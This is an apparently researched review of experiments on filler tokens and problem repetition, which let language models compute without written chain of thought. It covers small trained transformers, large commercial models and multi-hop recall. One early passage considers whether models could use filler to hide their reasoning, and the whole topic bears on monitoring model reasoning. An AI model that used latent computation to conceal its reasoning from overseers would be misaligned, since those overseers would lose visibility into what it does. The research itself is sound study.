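For a string with three ones, this is 1 − 1 + 1 = 1, so the number of ones is odd. Each check needs the whole string. In an ordinary language model, causal masking lets each position attend only to itself and earlier positions, so only the last bit's position can attend to the whole string. Every filler token after the string can also attend to all of it, so each can make one of the checks.

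When London and Kanade trained the models only on the final answer, none did better than chance at any length, so they added training labels, or hints, for intermediate results.

| Condition | Hints during training | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Causal masking, immediate answer | Parity of the bits so far | Falls to chance by 100 bits |
| No causal masking, immediate answer | Whether there are at least *j* ones | Near-perfect up to 200 bits |
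| Causal masking, one filler token per bit | Whether there are at least *j* ones | Better than without causal masking |

The filler model did best, but it also had better hints. Its labels spelled out the first half of a parallel solution, while the labels for the immediate-answer model with causal masking described a serial one that is hard to fit into two layers. London and Kanade had little choice, because without filler or a change to the masking, only the last position could learn the parallel checks. But the experiment can't separate the effect of the extra positions from that of the hints. It does show that ordinary training can fail to find a solution that exists.

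Pfau and colleagues give a reason to expect the same of language models. In most written reasoning, the result of one step determines the next step. Filler positions cannot work that way, so a model trained on such text would have to learn a parallel method on its own. London and Kanade agree, and conclude that there is little risk of models using filler to hide their reasoning.

That expectation has not held up well for recent models. Baherwani and colleagues found that many of the 13 models they tested gained from filler, so ordinary training can evidently produce models that benefit from it. But when they tried to train the ability into Qwen3-235B, neither reinforcement learning nor fine-tuning on examples gave a benefit that lasted at test time. A gain also does not show that a model uses anything like the constructions in the proofs. It could come from a much simpler use of the extra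 positions, or from something other than computation.

### Serial problems that fit within the layers

The theoretical limits apply as problems grow without bound, but filler tests use problems of a fixed and often small size. A large model can fit a chain of four or five steps within its layers, and filler might then help it complete the chain more reliably.

Brauer and colleagues found a large gain on a task of this kind. In one of their problems, *ab* = 51 and *da* = 2*ab* − 21, and the model has to find 3*da* − 79. It must compute 102, 81, 243 and 164 in that order, because each step needs the one before. Filler raised accuracy from 31% to 61% for DeepSeek-V3 and from 18% to 36% for Kimi K2, another large open model.

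The 31% shows that the chain already fits within DeepSeek-V3's 61 layers some of the time. Brauer and colleagues also found that the intermediate values appear in the same order, from earlier to later layers, with or without filler. Filler mainly spreads them over many positions, so it probably did not make a longer chain possible.

The filler could have made the existing chain more reliable in several ways. The position that produces the answer otherwise has to do most of the computation in a single vector. With filler, one position can store a result for others to use, or several can make the same calculation, so that a mistake at one matters less. Brauer and colleagues' results do not show which of these happens. A similar effect might explain GPT-4's gain on GSM8K in 2023, since those word problems also take only a few steps.

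Adding equations to the problem one at a time could test this account. Once the chain of equations is too long for the model's layers to work through, the gain from filler tokens should shrink towards zero, but a chain of thought should still help.

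## Small transformers trained to solve 3SUM with dots

Pfau and colleagues were the first to show clearly that dots can replace a chain of thought. Earlier experiments had tested existing language models with filler on standard benchmarks. Pfau and colleagues instead trained small transformers from scratch, with dots in the training data. They chose 3SUM, a problem that ought to suit filler because it has a quantifier depth of 3 but needs very few dependent steps.

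### The problem, solved by hand

A 3SUM question is a list of items, each a short row of digits such as 73. To add items, add each digit place separately and keep only the last digit of each result. So 73 + 27 = 90, because 7 + 2 = 9 and 3 + 7 = 10, which becomes 0. The answer is "True" if any three different items add up to zero in every place:

*x*ᵢ + *x*ⱼ + *x*ₖ = 0 (mod 10)

One of the paper's examples has four two-digit items: A = 01, B = 10, C = 73 and D = 27. One way to solve it is to add every pair and work out which third item would bring the total to zero.

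| Pair | Sum | Third item needed | In the list? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A + B | 11 | 99 | No |
| A + C | 74 | 36 | No |
| A + D | 28 | 82 | No |
| B + C | 83 | 27 | Yes, D |
| B + D | 37 | 73 | Yes, C |
| C + D | 90 | 10 | Yes, B |

The answer is "True" because B, C and D add up to 1 + 7 + 2 = 10 in the first position and 0 + 3 + 7 = 10 in the second. Checking pairs instead of triples saves no work with four items, which form six pairs and four triples, but it saves work with 12 items, which form 66 pairs and 220 triples.

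A transformer can carry out the same method with dots. In one layer, each dot's position attends to two of the items and adds them. In the next layer, it attends to the whole list and looks for an item that completes the triple. The position that produces the answer then attends to all the dots and outputs "True" if any of them has a match.

Every dot is the same token, so only a dot's position can determine which pair the model adds there. Pfau and colleagues made this easier by giving the model each item as a ready-made vector that marks its digits and its place in the list, instead of as text.

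A model that answers immediately can compute only at the positions of the items and the answer. It can do some of the adding at the items' positions, since D's position can attend to A, B and C, but the number of pairs grows much faster than the number of items.

### Longer lists and longer items

Pfau and colleagues used scaled-down Llama models, a standard open transformer design, with 34 million parameters, 4 layers and a hidden dimension of 384. They trained each model on 10 million examples and tested it on 2,000.

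Half of the filler models' training examples had dots between the question and the answer. The other half had a written chain of thought that went through the pairs in a fixed order (AB 11, AC 74, AD 28 and so on). Pfau and colleagues call this a parallelizable chain of thought because no sum in it depends on an earlier one. The test questions were followed only by dots. The comparison models trained on questions followed directly by answers, for 25 epochs (passes through the data) compared with 5 for the filler models.

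Both kinds of model learned the task with six items of three digits each, but the gap in accuracy widened as the lists got longer. At 12 items, the filler models were right 100% of the time and the immediate-answer models 66%. Pfau and colleagues describe 66% as near random, so one of the two answers was presumably more common.

The immediate-answer models failed only on longer lists, where there was more to compute, which suggests that they ran out of capacity. If they had also failed on short lists, the cause might have been the format of the data or a problem with their training.

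Pfau and colleagues also varied the number of digits in each item. The number of dots depends only on the number of items, so this did not change it. With eight items, filler began to help at six digits, and with ten items, three digits were enough. More digits give the model more to add and compare at each position, so this also points to a limit on capacity.

The second experiment also showed that harder items can produce a gap with fewer dots. This matters in practice because the whole sequence is already over 150 tokens long at 12 items, and a model with many more layers might need far longer lists, and so far more dots, before filler made any difference. But even the small model needed six-digit items at the shorter length, so Pfau and colleagues expected adding integers to be too simple for large models to gain from filler. They were wrong, as several later models do gain from filler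 on arithmetic.

This does not prove that a four-layer model cannot solve a 12-item list immediately. Pfau and colleagues cite a theoretical estimate by which a model with 10 million parameters could solve lists of up to 10,000 items. They consider the estimate unrealistically loose because it ignores how hard a solution is to learn. The 66% might reflect what this training method can find, and a better method might raise it.

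The training data also differed, since the filler models saw pair sums written out and the immediate-answer models in the list-length experiment saw no reasoning. Pfau and colleagues say they varied the baseline's training data to make it as strong as possible. In the experiment on digits, the baseline did best when its training included chains of thought, though these did not list the pair sums. The gap between 100% and 66% is therefore the combined effect of dots and suitable training.

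### 2SUM-Transform

In the second problem, 2SUM-Transform, the model must count the pairs in a list that add up to zero. A transformer can normally do this without filler, so Pfau and colleagues disguised the list by shifting its digits. They used one of ten sets of shifts and identified the set only after the last item, so the model can't recover the original items while it reads the list. A similar difficulty arises when a question comes at the end of a long document.

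In the chain-of-thought condition, the model wrote out the original items before answering.

| Condition | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 95.1% |
| Filler | 93.6% |
| Immediate answer | 78.7% |
| Always giving the most common answer | 63% |

The share of the chain-of-thought gain that filler recovers is

(93.6 − 78.7) / (95.1 − 78.7) = 14.9 / 16.4 ≈ 91%

which Pfau and colleagues give as 90%. Each accuracy is the best of five runs, because the results varied a lot from run to run. The immediate-answer model learned very little about the task. All the models reached 75% within the first epoch, which Pfau and colleagues attribute to patterns in how often each answer occurs, and this one improved only slightly after that. Adding chains of thought to its training data lowered its accuracy, so a lack of written reasoning in training doesn't explain the gap on this problem.

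However, the filler in this experiment varied with the question. It repeated the disguised items with dots between them, as in "97 . 80 . 94 .", to imitate a model that repeats a question back to the user. The model therefore received each disguised item again after the information about which shifts to undo. This is closer to repeating the problem than to adding a row of dots, so the 90% result may overstate what identical dots would achieve. The 3SUM experiment is better evidence that filler need not carry any information, because its filler was only dots.

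### Testing whether the model uses the dots

A model could score 100% on questions with dots without using the dots for computation. To check, Pfau and colleagues took a model trained on 14-item lists with 184 dots, froze everything below the final attention layer, and retrained that layer from scratch for each smaller number of dots. Accuracy rose steadily with more dots and reached 98% with 60% of them, or about 110. This is roughly the number expected from the pair method, because 14 items form 91 pairs.

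The retrained layer might be doing some of the computation itself. As a control, Pfau and colleagues repeated the procedure with a model trained on lists of ten single digits, which a model can solve without dots. Here 2% of the dots, the fewest they tried, were enough for 100% accuracy. Extra dots evidently don't raise the score when the model doesn't need them.

The control problem may be too easy. Ten digits form 120 triples, and each has a one-in-ten chance of adding up to zero, so nearly every random list contains at least one such triple. Unless the researchers balanced the lists, a model could score close to 100% by always answering "True".

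*Understanding Hidden Computations in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Bharadwaj, 2024) trained a model of the same size on lists of seven three-digit items and examined the dots with the logit lens, which converts an early layer's vector into token probabilities as if it came from the last layer. In the first two layers, the most likely tokens were mainly numbers from the input and from the written chain of thought. By the fourth layer, the dot was the most likely token, and a number from the chain was often second. Bharadwaj concludes that the model works through the reasoning in its early layers and then overwrites it with dots.

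A simpler possibility is that the second-placed numbers are just the model's next-best guess at what comes after the question, since half of Bharadwaj's training examples had a written chain in place of the dots. The model also may not have been relying on the dots, because seven items is close to the length at which Pfau and colleagues' models needed none.

### Training that did not work

Pfau and colleagues also trained models on examples with dots and no written chains, so these models never saw the pair sums written out. On lists of 14 three-digit items, their accuracy stayed near 71% in all three runs, no better than when models answered immediately. (The 71% is higher than the 66% at 12 items, possibly because longer lists contain more matches by chance.)

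A model trained on written chains gets feedback on every sum. The same layers process the dots, so what the model learns from writing "CD 90" can plausibly carry over to them. The dots themselves provide no such feedback, because the correct output at each one is another dot. A model trained only on dots has to learn the whole method from a single "True" or "False" at the end.

The written chains also had to be of the right kind. To imitate ordinary written reasoning, which is mostly serial, Pfau and colleagues used a second type of chain, which they call instance-adaptive. It adds the first digits of each triple and continues to the other digits only if the sum is zero. In the four-item example, the first digits are 0, 1, 7 and 2. Only B, C and D sum to zero in the first digit, so the chain checks the second digits of that triple and skips those of the other three triples.

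This is a sensible way to save effort when writing, but it does not teach a model to use dots. The calculation at each point in the chain varies from list to list, and the model cannot work out which one to do from a dot's position.

Pfau and colleagues trained nine models on a mixture of instance-adaptive chains and dots, with lists of 10, 12 and 14 items. Eight did no better with dots than models that answered immediately. The ninth, trained on 10-item lists, scored over 95%, but it still scored 93% with a tenth of the dots, so it was hardly using them.

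A staged curriculum is another way to get from written steps to filler. *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought* (2026) studies one for parity, the odd-or-even problem that London and Kanade used. The written chain combines the bits in pairs, then does the same with the results until one is left. Training begins with all of these results visible. Later stages replace them with blanks, one round at a time, until only blanks remain and the model computes each round in one of its layers. Like the pair sums in 3SUM, this curriculum requires someone to know a parallel method in advance and write it out for the model.

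### What carries over to large models

The 3SUM result shows that a standard transformer can learn to use dots while training on ordinary next-token prediction. The size of the gain is weak evidence about large language models, because Pfau and colleagues designed the problem to need filler and the training data to teach the model to use it. *Filler tokens don’t allow sequential reasoning*, a forum post, points out that even with hand-made examples and custom positional information, the model learned to use the dots for only one problem. Its author would be surprised if a language model accidentally learned a general method during reinforcement learning.

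Pfau and colleagues thought that the language models of early 2024 were unlikely to benefit from filler, but they did not expect this to be permanent. They expected filler use to emerge if parallelizable problems come up often enough in natural language and ordinary text provides parallelizable supervision.

Later models gained from filler without any training aimed at it, including the two that Brauer and colleagues studied, DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2. Pfau and colleagues thought this was possible, but the gains don't show what in the training data produced them, so they don't establish that the two conditions Pfau and colleagues gave are the reason.

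Attempts to train existing models to use filler tokens have mostly failed, including those by Baherwani and colleagues on Qwen3-235B. They fine-tuned the model on arithmetic problems with filler that Claude Opus 4.5 had generated, and they used reinforcement learning that rewarded only the correct answer. After the reinforcement learning, Qwen scored 73.6% on 10,000 multiplication problems with filler and 73.2% without, a difference well within the noise. Neither method showed the model any intermediate results, so both resemble the dots-only training that failed on 3SUM more than the mixture that worked.

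Another forum post, *attempting base model inference scaling with filler tokens*, describes a similar failure on ordinary text. Its author fine-tuned four models on text in which every token appeared twice, and measured how well they predicted the original tokens. The models almost never did better than they had on normal text, though one from DeepSeek improved marginally. The fine-tuning trained only a small set of added parameters, and the author suspects that this or too little training might be to blame. But here too, the training data didn't show the models what to compute at the extra positions.

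Large models may have learned to use extra positions through training that has little to do with written reasoning. Pfau and colleagues cite earlier research in which the vectors at one position help a language model predict tokens several places later. Training on ordinary text rewards this because it makes the later predictions more accurate. In an example from the discussion under *Filler tokens don’t allow sequential reasoning*, a prompt lists Paris, Washington DC and London and then asks which country the second city is in. The model has probably looked up all three countries while reading the list. Those lookups are independent and happen at separate positions, much like the pair sums in 3SUM, and the model could have learned to do them without ever seeing a parallelizable chain of thought.

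## Large models answering mathematics problems without written reasoning

By late 2025, many commercial language models solved more mathematics problems when filler came before the answer, even though the experimenter had not trained them to use it. Greenblatt's *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* showed this in tests of 17 models from five companies. With the numbers 1 to 300 as filler, Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy on competition problems rose from 45.2% to 51.0%. With the numbers 1 to 100, its accuracy on generated arithmetic rose from 46.8% to 58.7%. Two years earlier, *LLMs are (mostly) not helped by filler tokens* had reported a possible gain for only one model, on one of four kinds of problem.

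### The problems and the statistics

Greenblatt generated 3,000 arithmetic problems, each with five to seven operations on whole numbers between −99 and 99. The filler runs seem to have used only 600, since all their accuracies are multiples of 1/600. The 907 competition problems are mostly easy. About 600 come from MATHCOUNTS, an American contest for middle schools, and most of the rest from Hungarian high school contests. In one, the solver must count the ways police can handcuff an octopus's eight tentacles in pairs. The answer is 7 × 5 × 3 × 1 = 105, which takes little arithmetic once the problem is set up.

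Better-known benchmarks were unsuitable because Opus 4.5 seemed to have memorised answers, and filler cannot help a model work out an answer it already remembers. The model answered 80% to 90% of their problems immediately, and its accuracy was unrelated to their difficulty. On the new problems, accuracy fell smoothly with difficulty. Memorisation may also explain why a reader of the Redwood Research blog found no significant filler gain for DeepSeek-V3, as the reader had not checked whether the model had seen the test questions before.

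Every prompt included ten solved examples and the "Answer:" prefix. Greenblatt compared results with and without filler using a paired t-test, which uses the difference between the two conditions on each problem. A problem counts as 1 if the model solves it only with filler, −1 if it solves it only without filler, and 0 if the filler makes no difference. Most problems count as 0 because they are easy enough to solve in both conditions or too hard to solve in either.

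An unpaired test would treat the two conditions as if they used different problems, so it would have to allow for one set being easier by chance. For Opus 4.5's gain of 5.8 points on the competition problems, the standard error would be about 2.3 points. If filler had no effect, a 5.8-point difference would arise by chance about once in 80 experiments. Pairing halves the standard error and lowers that probability to about 4 in 10 million. The lower probability implies that filler corrected roughly 80 answers and spoiled roughly 30.

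### Length and kind of filler

The table gives accuracy in percent for several lengths of filler. The first column shows the last number in the count, not the number of tokens.

| Counting to | Competition: Opus 4.5 | Opus 4 | Sonnet 4 | Arithmetic: Opus 4.5 | Opus 4 | Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filler | 45.2 | 37.0 | 30.2 | 46.8 | 44.0 | 36.8 | 15.8 |
| 30 | 49.0 | 41.1 | 33.7 | 56.5 | 51.2 | 41.3 | 16.0 |
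| 100 | 50.5 | 43.1 | 35.6 | 58.7 | 52.2 | 42.5 | 14.3 |
| 300 | 51.0 | 44.0 | 35.5 | 57.5 | 55.0 | 42.3 | 14.5 |
| 1,000 | 51.5 | 41.2 | 33.5 | 55.5 | 55.0 | 39.2 | 11.0 |
| 3,000 | 50.2 | 40.6 | 32.6 | – | – | – | – |

Opus 4.5 gets most of its gain from the first few dozen filler tokens. Counting to 30 produces two thirds of its 5.8-point gain on competition problems and four fifths of its 11.9-point gain on arithmetic. A problem with six operations has only a handful of intermediate results, so the model may not be able to use more than a few dozen extra positions.

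Accuracy then levels off and usually falls. Some of the drops are small enough to be noise, such as the last one for Opus 4.5 on competition problems, but the pattern recurs across models. GPT-4.1, which never clearly gained from filler, ended almost 5 points below its accuracy when answering immediately.

Jang and colleagues saw a much steeper fall in accuracy when they put spaces before the answer in small open models. On MMLU, Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy rose from 65.0% without filler to 67.5% with 512 spaces, then dropped to 32.5% with 2,048. With 8,192 spaces, Qwen2.5-32B scored 17.2%, worse than guessing among four options. Jang and colleagues think such long repetitions were rare in the models' training data. Opus 4.5's accuracy may have fallen less, even with a far longer filler, because its filler was counting, which is more natural text than thousands of spaces.

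Filler other than numbers also works. On the competition problems, Opus 4.5 scored 50% with repeated dots and 51% with 300 words of lorem ipsum, a scrambled Latin placeholder text. Numbers therefore don't seem to help by priming the model for mathematics. Changing the wording of the prompt made almost no difference.

### Which models gain

Greenblatt chose one filler length for each set of problems, based on the sweeps over Anthropic's models, and used it for all the other models. These lengths may not suit every model. In the table, "filler" means counting to 100 for arithmetic and to 300 for competition problems. "Repeats" means the problem appears ten times for arithmetic and five times for competition problems.

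| Model | Arithmetic: immediate | Filler | Repeats | Competition: immediate | Filler | Repeats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 46.8 | 58.7 | 59.8 | 45.2 | 51.0 | 51.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 43.2 | 56.8 | 60.3 | 39.4 | 46.1 | 46.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 53.2 | 31.8 | 68.3 | 46.1 | 53.3 | 53.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 25.0 | 26.2 | 33.3 | 27.0 | 29.1 | 31.0 |
| Qwen3-235B | 16.2 | 15.0 | 15.5 | 31.6 | 32.7 | 35.8 |
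| DeepSeek-V3 | 16.7 | 18.0 | 17.2 | 28.2 | 30.4 | 29.8 |
| GPT-5.1 | 15.7 | 14.2 | 13.5 | 20.9 | 20.4 | 20.3 |
| GPT-4o | 15.0 | 14.2 | 14.3 | 19.2 | 18.4 | 19.1 |

GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 gained nothing from filler or repeats on either set. Their low scores explain only part of this, because Claude Sonnet 3.5 and GPT-5.1 both immediately answered 20.9% of competition problems correctly, but repeats raised Sonnet 3.5's score to 26.1%. Claude Opus 3 was the earliest model with a measurable gain, from 19.2% to 21.9%. GPT-4o also started at 19.2% but did not improve. Greenblatt tested these two Claude models only with repeats, so the results do not show when filler began to help.

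Gemini 3 Pro had the strangest results. Filler cut its arithmetic accuracy by 21 points, although repeating the problem raised it by 15 and a longer filler helped on competition problems. Greenblatt doesn't explain this, but the model may not always have answered immediately. Google offers no way to turn off this model's reasoning, so in a later experiment Greenblatt prefilled its reply and marked any response that contained reasoning as wrong. If the same rule applied here, a filler prompt that made the model reason more often would lower its score even if its arithmetic was just as good.

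DeepSeek-V3's gain depended heavily on the problems. It gained 1.3 points on this arithmetic, which is within the noise, but 30 points on the chains of equations from Brauer and colleagues.

Jang and colleagues found the largest gains in the smallest of their five main models, which seems to contradict Greenblatt's results. But their 12.4-point gain for the 1.7-billion-parameter SmolLM2 is the best result from many combinations of filler type, length and benchmark, and picking the best of many results tends to overstate the effect. With spaces as filler on MMLU, the gain was at most 3.9 points. The four-billion-parameter Gemma 3 lost accuracy at every length, so there isn't a simple trend with size.

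They also tested copies of OLMo 2 13B that its developers saved during training. For most of pretraining, when the model learns to predict text, adding 64 line breaks as filler lowered its accuracy on science questions. The effect became slightly positive only near the end of pretraining, and was about one point during the later training on instructions. This fits Greenblatt's finding that filler helps only more capable models, though the effect is small.

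*Measuring no CoT math time horizon (single forward pass)* (Greenblatt, 2025) converts accuracy to a time horizon to compare gains between models of different ability. The horizon is how long a person would need for problems that the model solves half the time. The human times are Opus 4.5's estimates for a strong high school competitor. Once a model can benefit from repeats, they lengthen its horizon by about 0.4 doublings, a factor of 2^0.4 ≈ 1.3, so a three-minute horizon becomes about four minutes. Filler produces the same gain in the best models, but its benefit increases more gradually with ability.

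### Repeating the problem

Repeating the problem gives the model extra positions, as filler does, but these positions also contain the problem. In "(77 − −56) − …", the position of the first 77 can't attend to anything after it, so the model processes that number without information about the operations that follow. In a second copy, the position of 77 can attend to the whole first copy. The model also receives the number again as input to its first layer, while at a filler position it has to fetch the number through attention before using it.

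Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2025), in *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs*, tested whether stating the whole prompt twice helps models that are asked not to reason, using seven models from Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek. Repetition significantly improved results in 47 of 70 combinations of model and benchmark, and significantly worsened them in none. The threshold for significance was lenient (p < 0.1), but chance alone would produce only three or four such improvements.

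Leviathan and colleagues' results fit the idea that a second copy of the prompt makes up for the model's inability to look ahead. The gains were larger when a multiple-choice prompt listed the options before the question, so that the model first read the options without knowing the question. When asked for the 25th name after reading a list of 50, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite was right 21% of the time with one copy and 97% with two. Repetition made little difference when the models reasoned step by step, with 5 wins, 1 loss and 22 ties. The researchers point out that written reasoning often starts by restating the question anyway.

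A control experiment padded the prompt with periods to the length of the repeated version, and accuracy did not improve. This does not contradict Greenblatt's results, because the padded prompt included an instruction to ignore the periods, and two of the seven models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, also gained little or nothing from filler in Greenblatt's tests. GPT-4o gained from repetition on the list tasks but not on Greenblatt's mathematics problems. A model can therefore benefit from a second reading without being able to use extra positions for calculation.

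In Greenblatt's weaker models, repeating the problem helped more reliably than adding filler. Qwen3-235B gained 4.2 points from repeats on competition problems and a non-significant 1.1 from filler. GPT-5.2 gained 8.3 points from repeats on arithmetic and 1.2 from filler. For Opus 4.5, the gains were nearly equal. This is likely because filler also comes after the whole problem, so a model that can retrieve the problem's numbers while processing the filler may not need a second copy.

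The gain from repeats also levels off but hardly declines. On all 3,000 arithmetic problems, Opus 4.5 scored as follows:

| Times the problem appears | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (%) | 46.2 | 55.1 | 58.5 | 59.9 | 60.4 | 59.8 | 59.9 |

Repeating the question can also improve a score for reasons that have little to do with calculation. In later tests on sums of two facts, five copies of the question raised Opus 4.5 from 64.7% to 84.7% when the prompt had no solved examples. Adding ten examples to the five copies raised the score only to 85.7%, so the repeats had already provided nearly all the benefit of the examples. Greenblatt does not know why. Repeats are therefore a poor substitute for filler when measuring the effect of extra computation, but they are useful for finding out how well a model can do without written reasoning.

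### How much of the reasoning gain filler recovers

Greenblatt also let Opus 4.5 reason for up to 12,000 tokens on the competition problems, and it solved 90.6% of them. The share of the gain from reasoning that filler recovers is

(51.0 − 45.2) / (90.6 − 45.2) = 5.8 / 45.4 ≈ 13%

Allowing for the noise in the filler gain, the share could be anywhere from about 8% to 18%.

The filler and reasoning conditions did not use the same number of tokens. Counting to 300 takes around 600 tokens, a twentieth of the reasoning limit, although the model may not have used the whole limit on every problem. But filler probably doesn't do worse because it has fewer tokens, since counting to 3,000 takes around 6,000 tokens, half the limit, and its share is 11%.

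There is no score with written reasoning for the generated arithmetic problems, but because accuracy cannot exceed 100%, reasoning could add at most 53.2 percentage points. Filler added 11.9 points, so if reasoning does not lower accuracy, filler recovered at least 22% of the gain from reasoning. Filler therefore seems to recover a larger share of that gain in arithmetic than in competition problems, where a model may also have to find a method.

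### Beyond arithmetic

Both sets of problems involve a lot of arithmetic, and Greenblatt says the results are consistent with filler helping only with the arithmetic. Filler and repeats also helped on problems where arithmetic is a small part of the difficulty for a person, but the model might know immediately how to solve such a problem and still get the arithmetic wrong. It would be difficult to tell which kinds of mistake the filler or repeats corrected, because a model that answers immediately leaves no working to check.

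In a follow-up, *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, Greenblatt (January 2026) tested the recall of facts instead, using questions in which each fact leads to the next. A two-hop question is "What element has atomic number (the age at which Tesla died)?" One three-hop question asks on what day of the month the winner of the Nobel Prize in Physics in (1900 + the atomic number of iodine) was born. The model has to recall the atomic number, then the winner, then the winner's birthday. Some questions include a simple addition like this one, but the main difficulty is recalling the right facts in order.

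Filler counting to 300 had a large effect on accuracy:

| Model | Two hops: immediate | Two hops: filler | Three hops: immediate | Three hops: filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46% | 60% | 18% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 17% | 31% | 5% | 7% |

Opus 4.5 answered 99.7% of the individual steps correctly, and 96.8% of the full questions when it could reason, so lack of knowledge does not explain the low scores. Greenblatt designed the questions so that always giving the most common answer would score below 5%.

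The Gemini figures need some caution because Greenblatt had to prefill the model's replies to stop it from reasoning. Hidden reasoning could have raised its scores, but Greenblatt puts the chance of a large overestimate slightly below 10%. Replies were limited to 20 tokens, and lifting that limit changed little. The gain from filler could also be overstated, because replies with visible reasoning counted as wrong, and on a related set of questions Gemini often gave invalid replies when there was no filler. If that happened here too, part of the rise from 18% to 34% would come from better compliance with the instructions. Opus 4 doesn't have this problem, and its two-hop accuracy still nearly doubled.

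Filler also helps beyond arithmetic, on problems whose steps depend on one another, as long as the model can already solve them some of the time. Opus 4 rarely solved three-hop problems and gained only 2 points on them, and every model was at or near chance on four-hop problems. These results are expected given the limit on serial depth, though a model could also fail because each extra lookup adds another chance of error.

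Greenblatt also asked models to add up several numerical facts that can be recalled independently, such as Byron's age at death and the number of symphonies Bruckner composed. Filler helped substantially. Models were better at adding *N* facts than at following a chain of *N* hops, but the difference was smaller than Greenblatt had expected, which suggests that recalling and combining many facts at once is also hard for them.

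Newer models can chain more steps, or hops, without any filler. Subramani (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning*, wrote 24 prompts and ran each at least 20 times on two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol, with no reasoning tokens. One question requires the model to find the national capital farthest down the Danube, identify the inventor its airport is named after, count the letters in the inventor's surname, and name the element with that atomic number. Astra answered it correctly 70% of the time and Sol never did. Subramani estimates Astra's limit at about four or five hops and Sol's at two or three.

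Astra is a looped transformer, which passes its vectors through some of its layers more than once. Subramani suspects that looping helps because it gives the model several chances to look up facts stored in its early layers. OpenAI instead attributes the improvement to the model being more intelligent. If looping is the cause, Astra has gained serial depth, which filler tokens cannot provide.

There is little sign of a benefit on ordinary text. In *attempting base model inference scaling with filler tokens*, fine-tuning on doubled tokens failed. The choice of training text does not explain the failure, because a control model fine-tuned on the same text without the copies performed as well as the original model. But the score was an average over all the text in web pages, news articles and podcast transcripts. Few words in such text depend on a calculation or a chain of facts, so a gain on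 those few would barely change the average.

Greenblatt initially described the filler gains on mathematics as a basic form of metacognition, meaning that a model was "somewhat flexibly deciding what to think about" at the filler positions. One reader suggested that the model might instead try a different approach at each position, which would improve its odds as several attempts would. Another thought it was just doing more operations in parallel. Greenblatt agreed that the effect could be something less interesting and that another word would have been better. A higher score cannot show whether a model chose what to work on, because a model that ran the same fixed routine at the filler positions for every arithmetic problem could gain just as much.

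## Thirteen models and seventeen kinds of filler

Greenblatt used only counting as filler, apart from a brief check on Claude Opus 4.5, so those tests don't establish how much the choice of filler matters. In July 2026, Baherwani and colleagues published a wider comparison. They tested 13 models with the numbers 1 to 100 as filler, and three of those models with 17 kinds of filler.

### The tasks and the fillers

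The first task is to multiply two four-digit numbers, as in "What is 4821 times 7306?" Most models get over 90% of three-digit multiplications right without reasoning, while five-digit ones are too hard for them, so four digits leave room for accuracy to rise or fall. The second task is nested arithmetic, modeled on Greenblatt's problems. The third is to read a short piece of code and count the variables that receive a value. If the code sets *a* to 3, then *b* to *a* + 1, then *a* to *b*, the answer is 2, because *a* counts only once.

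Every condition uses the same 1,000 problems per task. The questions are short so that the filler adds a lot to the computation a model can do on them.

Seven of the fillers are numbers: counting, Fibonacci numbers, primes, squares, the digits of pi, random numbers, and numbers written as words. Another seven are lists of letters or words: the alphabet, the NATO alphabet (alpha, bravo, charlie), animals, fruits, colours, US states and lorem ipsum. The last three are the word "pause" repeated, ellipses, and random strings such as "xQ7 bR2". Each filler, including the random ones, is the same for every problem.

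A word like "pause" can be a single token, while a large Fibonacci number takes several. For each model and filler, Baherwani and colleagues therefore chose the number of words that came closest to the target length in the model's own tokenizer. Otherwise, a difference in results between two fillers might only reflect their lengths. Brauer and colleagues had the open model Kimi K2.5 write its own filler, which it did in 71% of attempts. On those attempts, its accuracy on systems of equations rose from 28.7% to 39.2% with 25 dots and to 45.8% with a count to 25. The count probably also gave the model more positions, because a numeral such as "5" takes two tokens, so length may explain some of the 6.6-point gap between the two fillers.

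### Results across models

The comparison of 13 models uses ten solved examples and, as filler, the numbers 1 to 100, which take about 200 tokens. The table gives each model's accuracy when answering immediately, in percent, and its gain from filler, in percentage points. An asterisk marks models whose developers do not allow prefilling.

| Model | Arithmetic: immediate | Gain | Multiplication: immediate | Gain |
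|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6* | 61.7 | +30.0 | 65.7 | +7.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.8 | +11.2 | 71.8 | +10.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 51.0 | +10.7 | 96.0 | +1.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 31.5 | +8.7 | 61.0 | +4.8 |
| GPT-5.2* | 23.2 | +3.0 | 33.2 | −2.3 |
| GPT-5.5* | 99.8 | +0.1 | 98.5 | +1.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.5 | −1.8 | 70.6 | +7.3 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 13.6 | +0.6 | 77.0 | +5.7 |
| GLM-4.7 | 12.4 | +0.2 | 31.5 | +4.3 |
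| Kimi K2.5 | 23.4 | −0.6 | 92.0 | +3.1 |
| GLM-5 | 11.9 | +1.5 | 42.2 | −3.0 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 18.9 | −2.9 | 99.3 | −0.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 11.0 | −1.3 | 69.6 | −0.4 |

With 1,000 problems, the difference between two accuracies near 50% has a standard error of about 2.2 points. Changes of less than about 4 points could therefore be noise, although the errors are smaller for accuracies near 0% or 100%. (Baherwani and colleagues describe their margins as 95% confidence intervals, but the figures match a single standard error.)

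Opus 4.5's gain on arithmetic is close to the 11.9 points that Greenblatt measured on similar problems. The 30-point gain for Opus 4.6 is not reliable. Its margin of error implies that the researchers counted only about 80 of the 1,000 replies with filler. They discarded the rest because the model reasoned in them.

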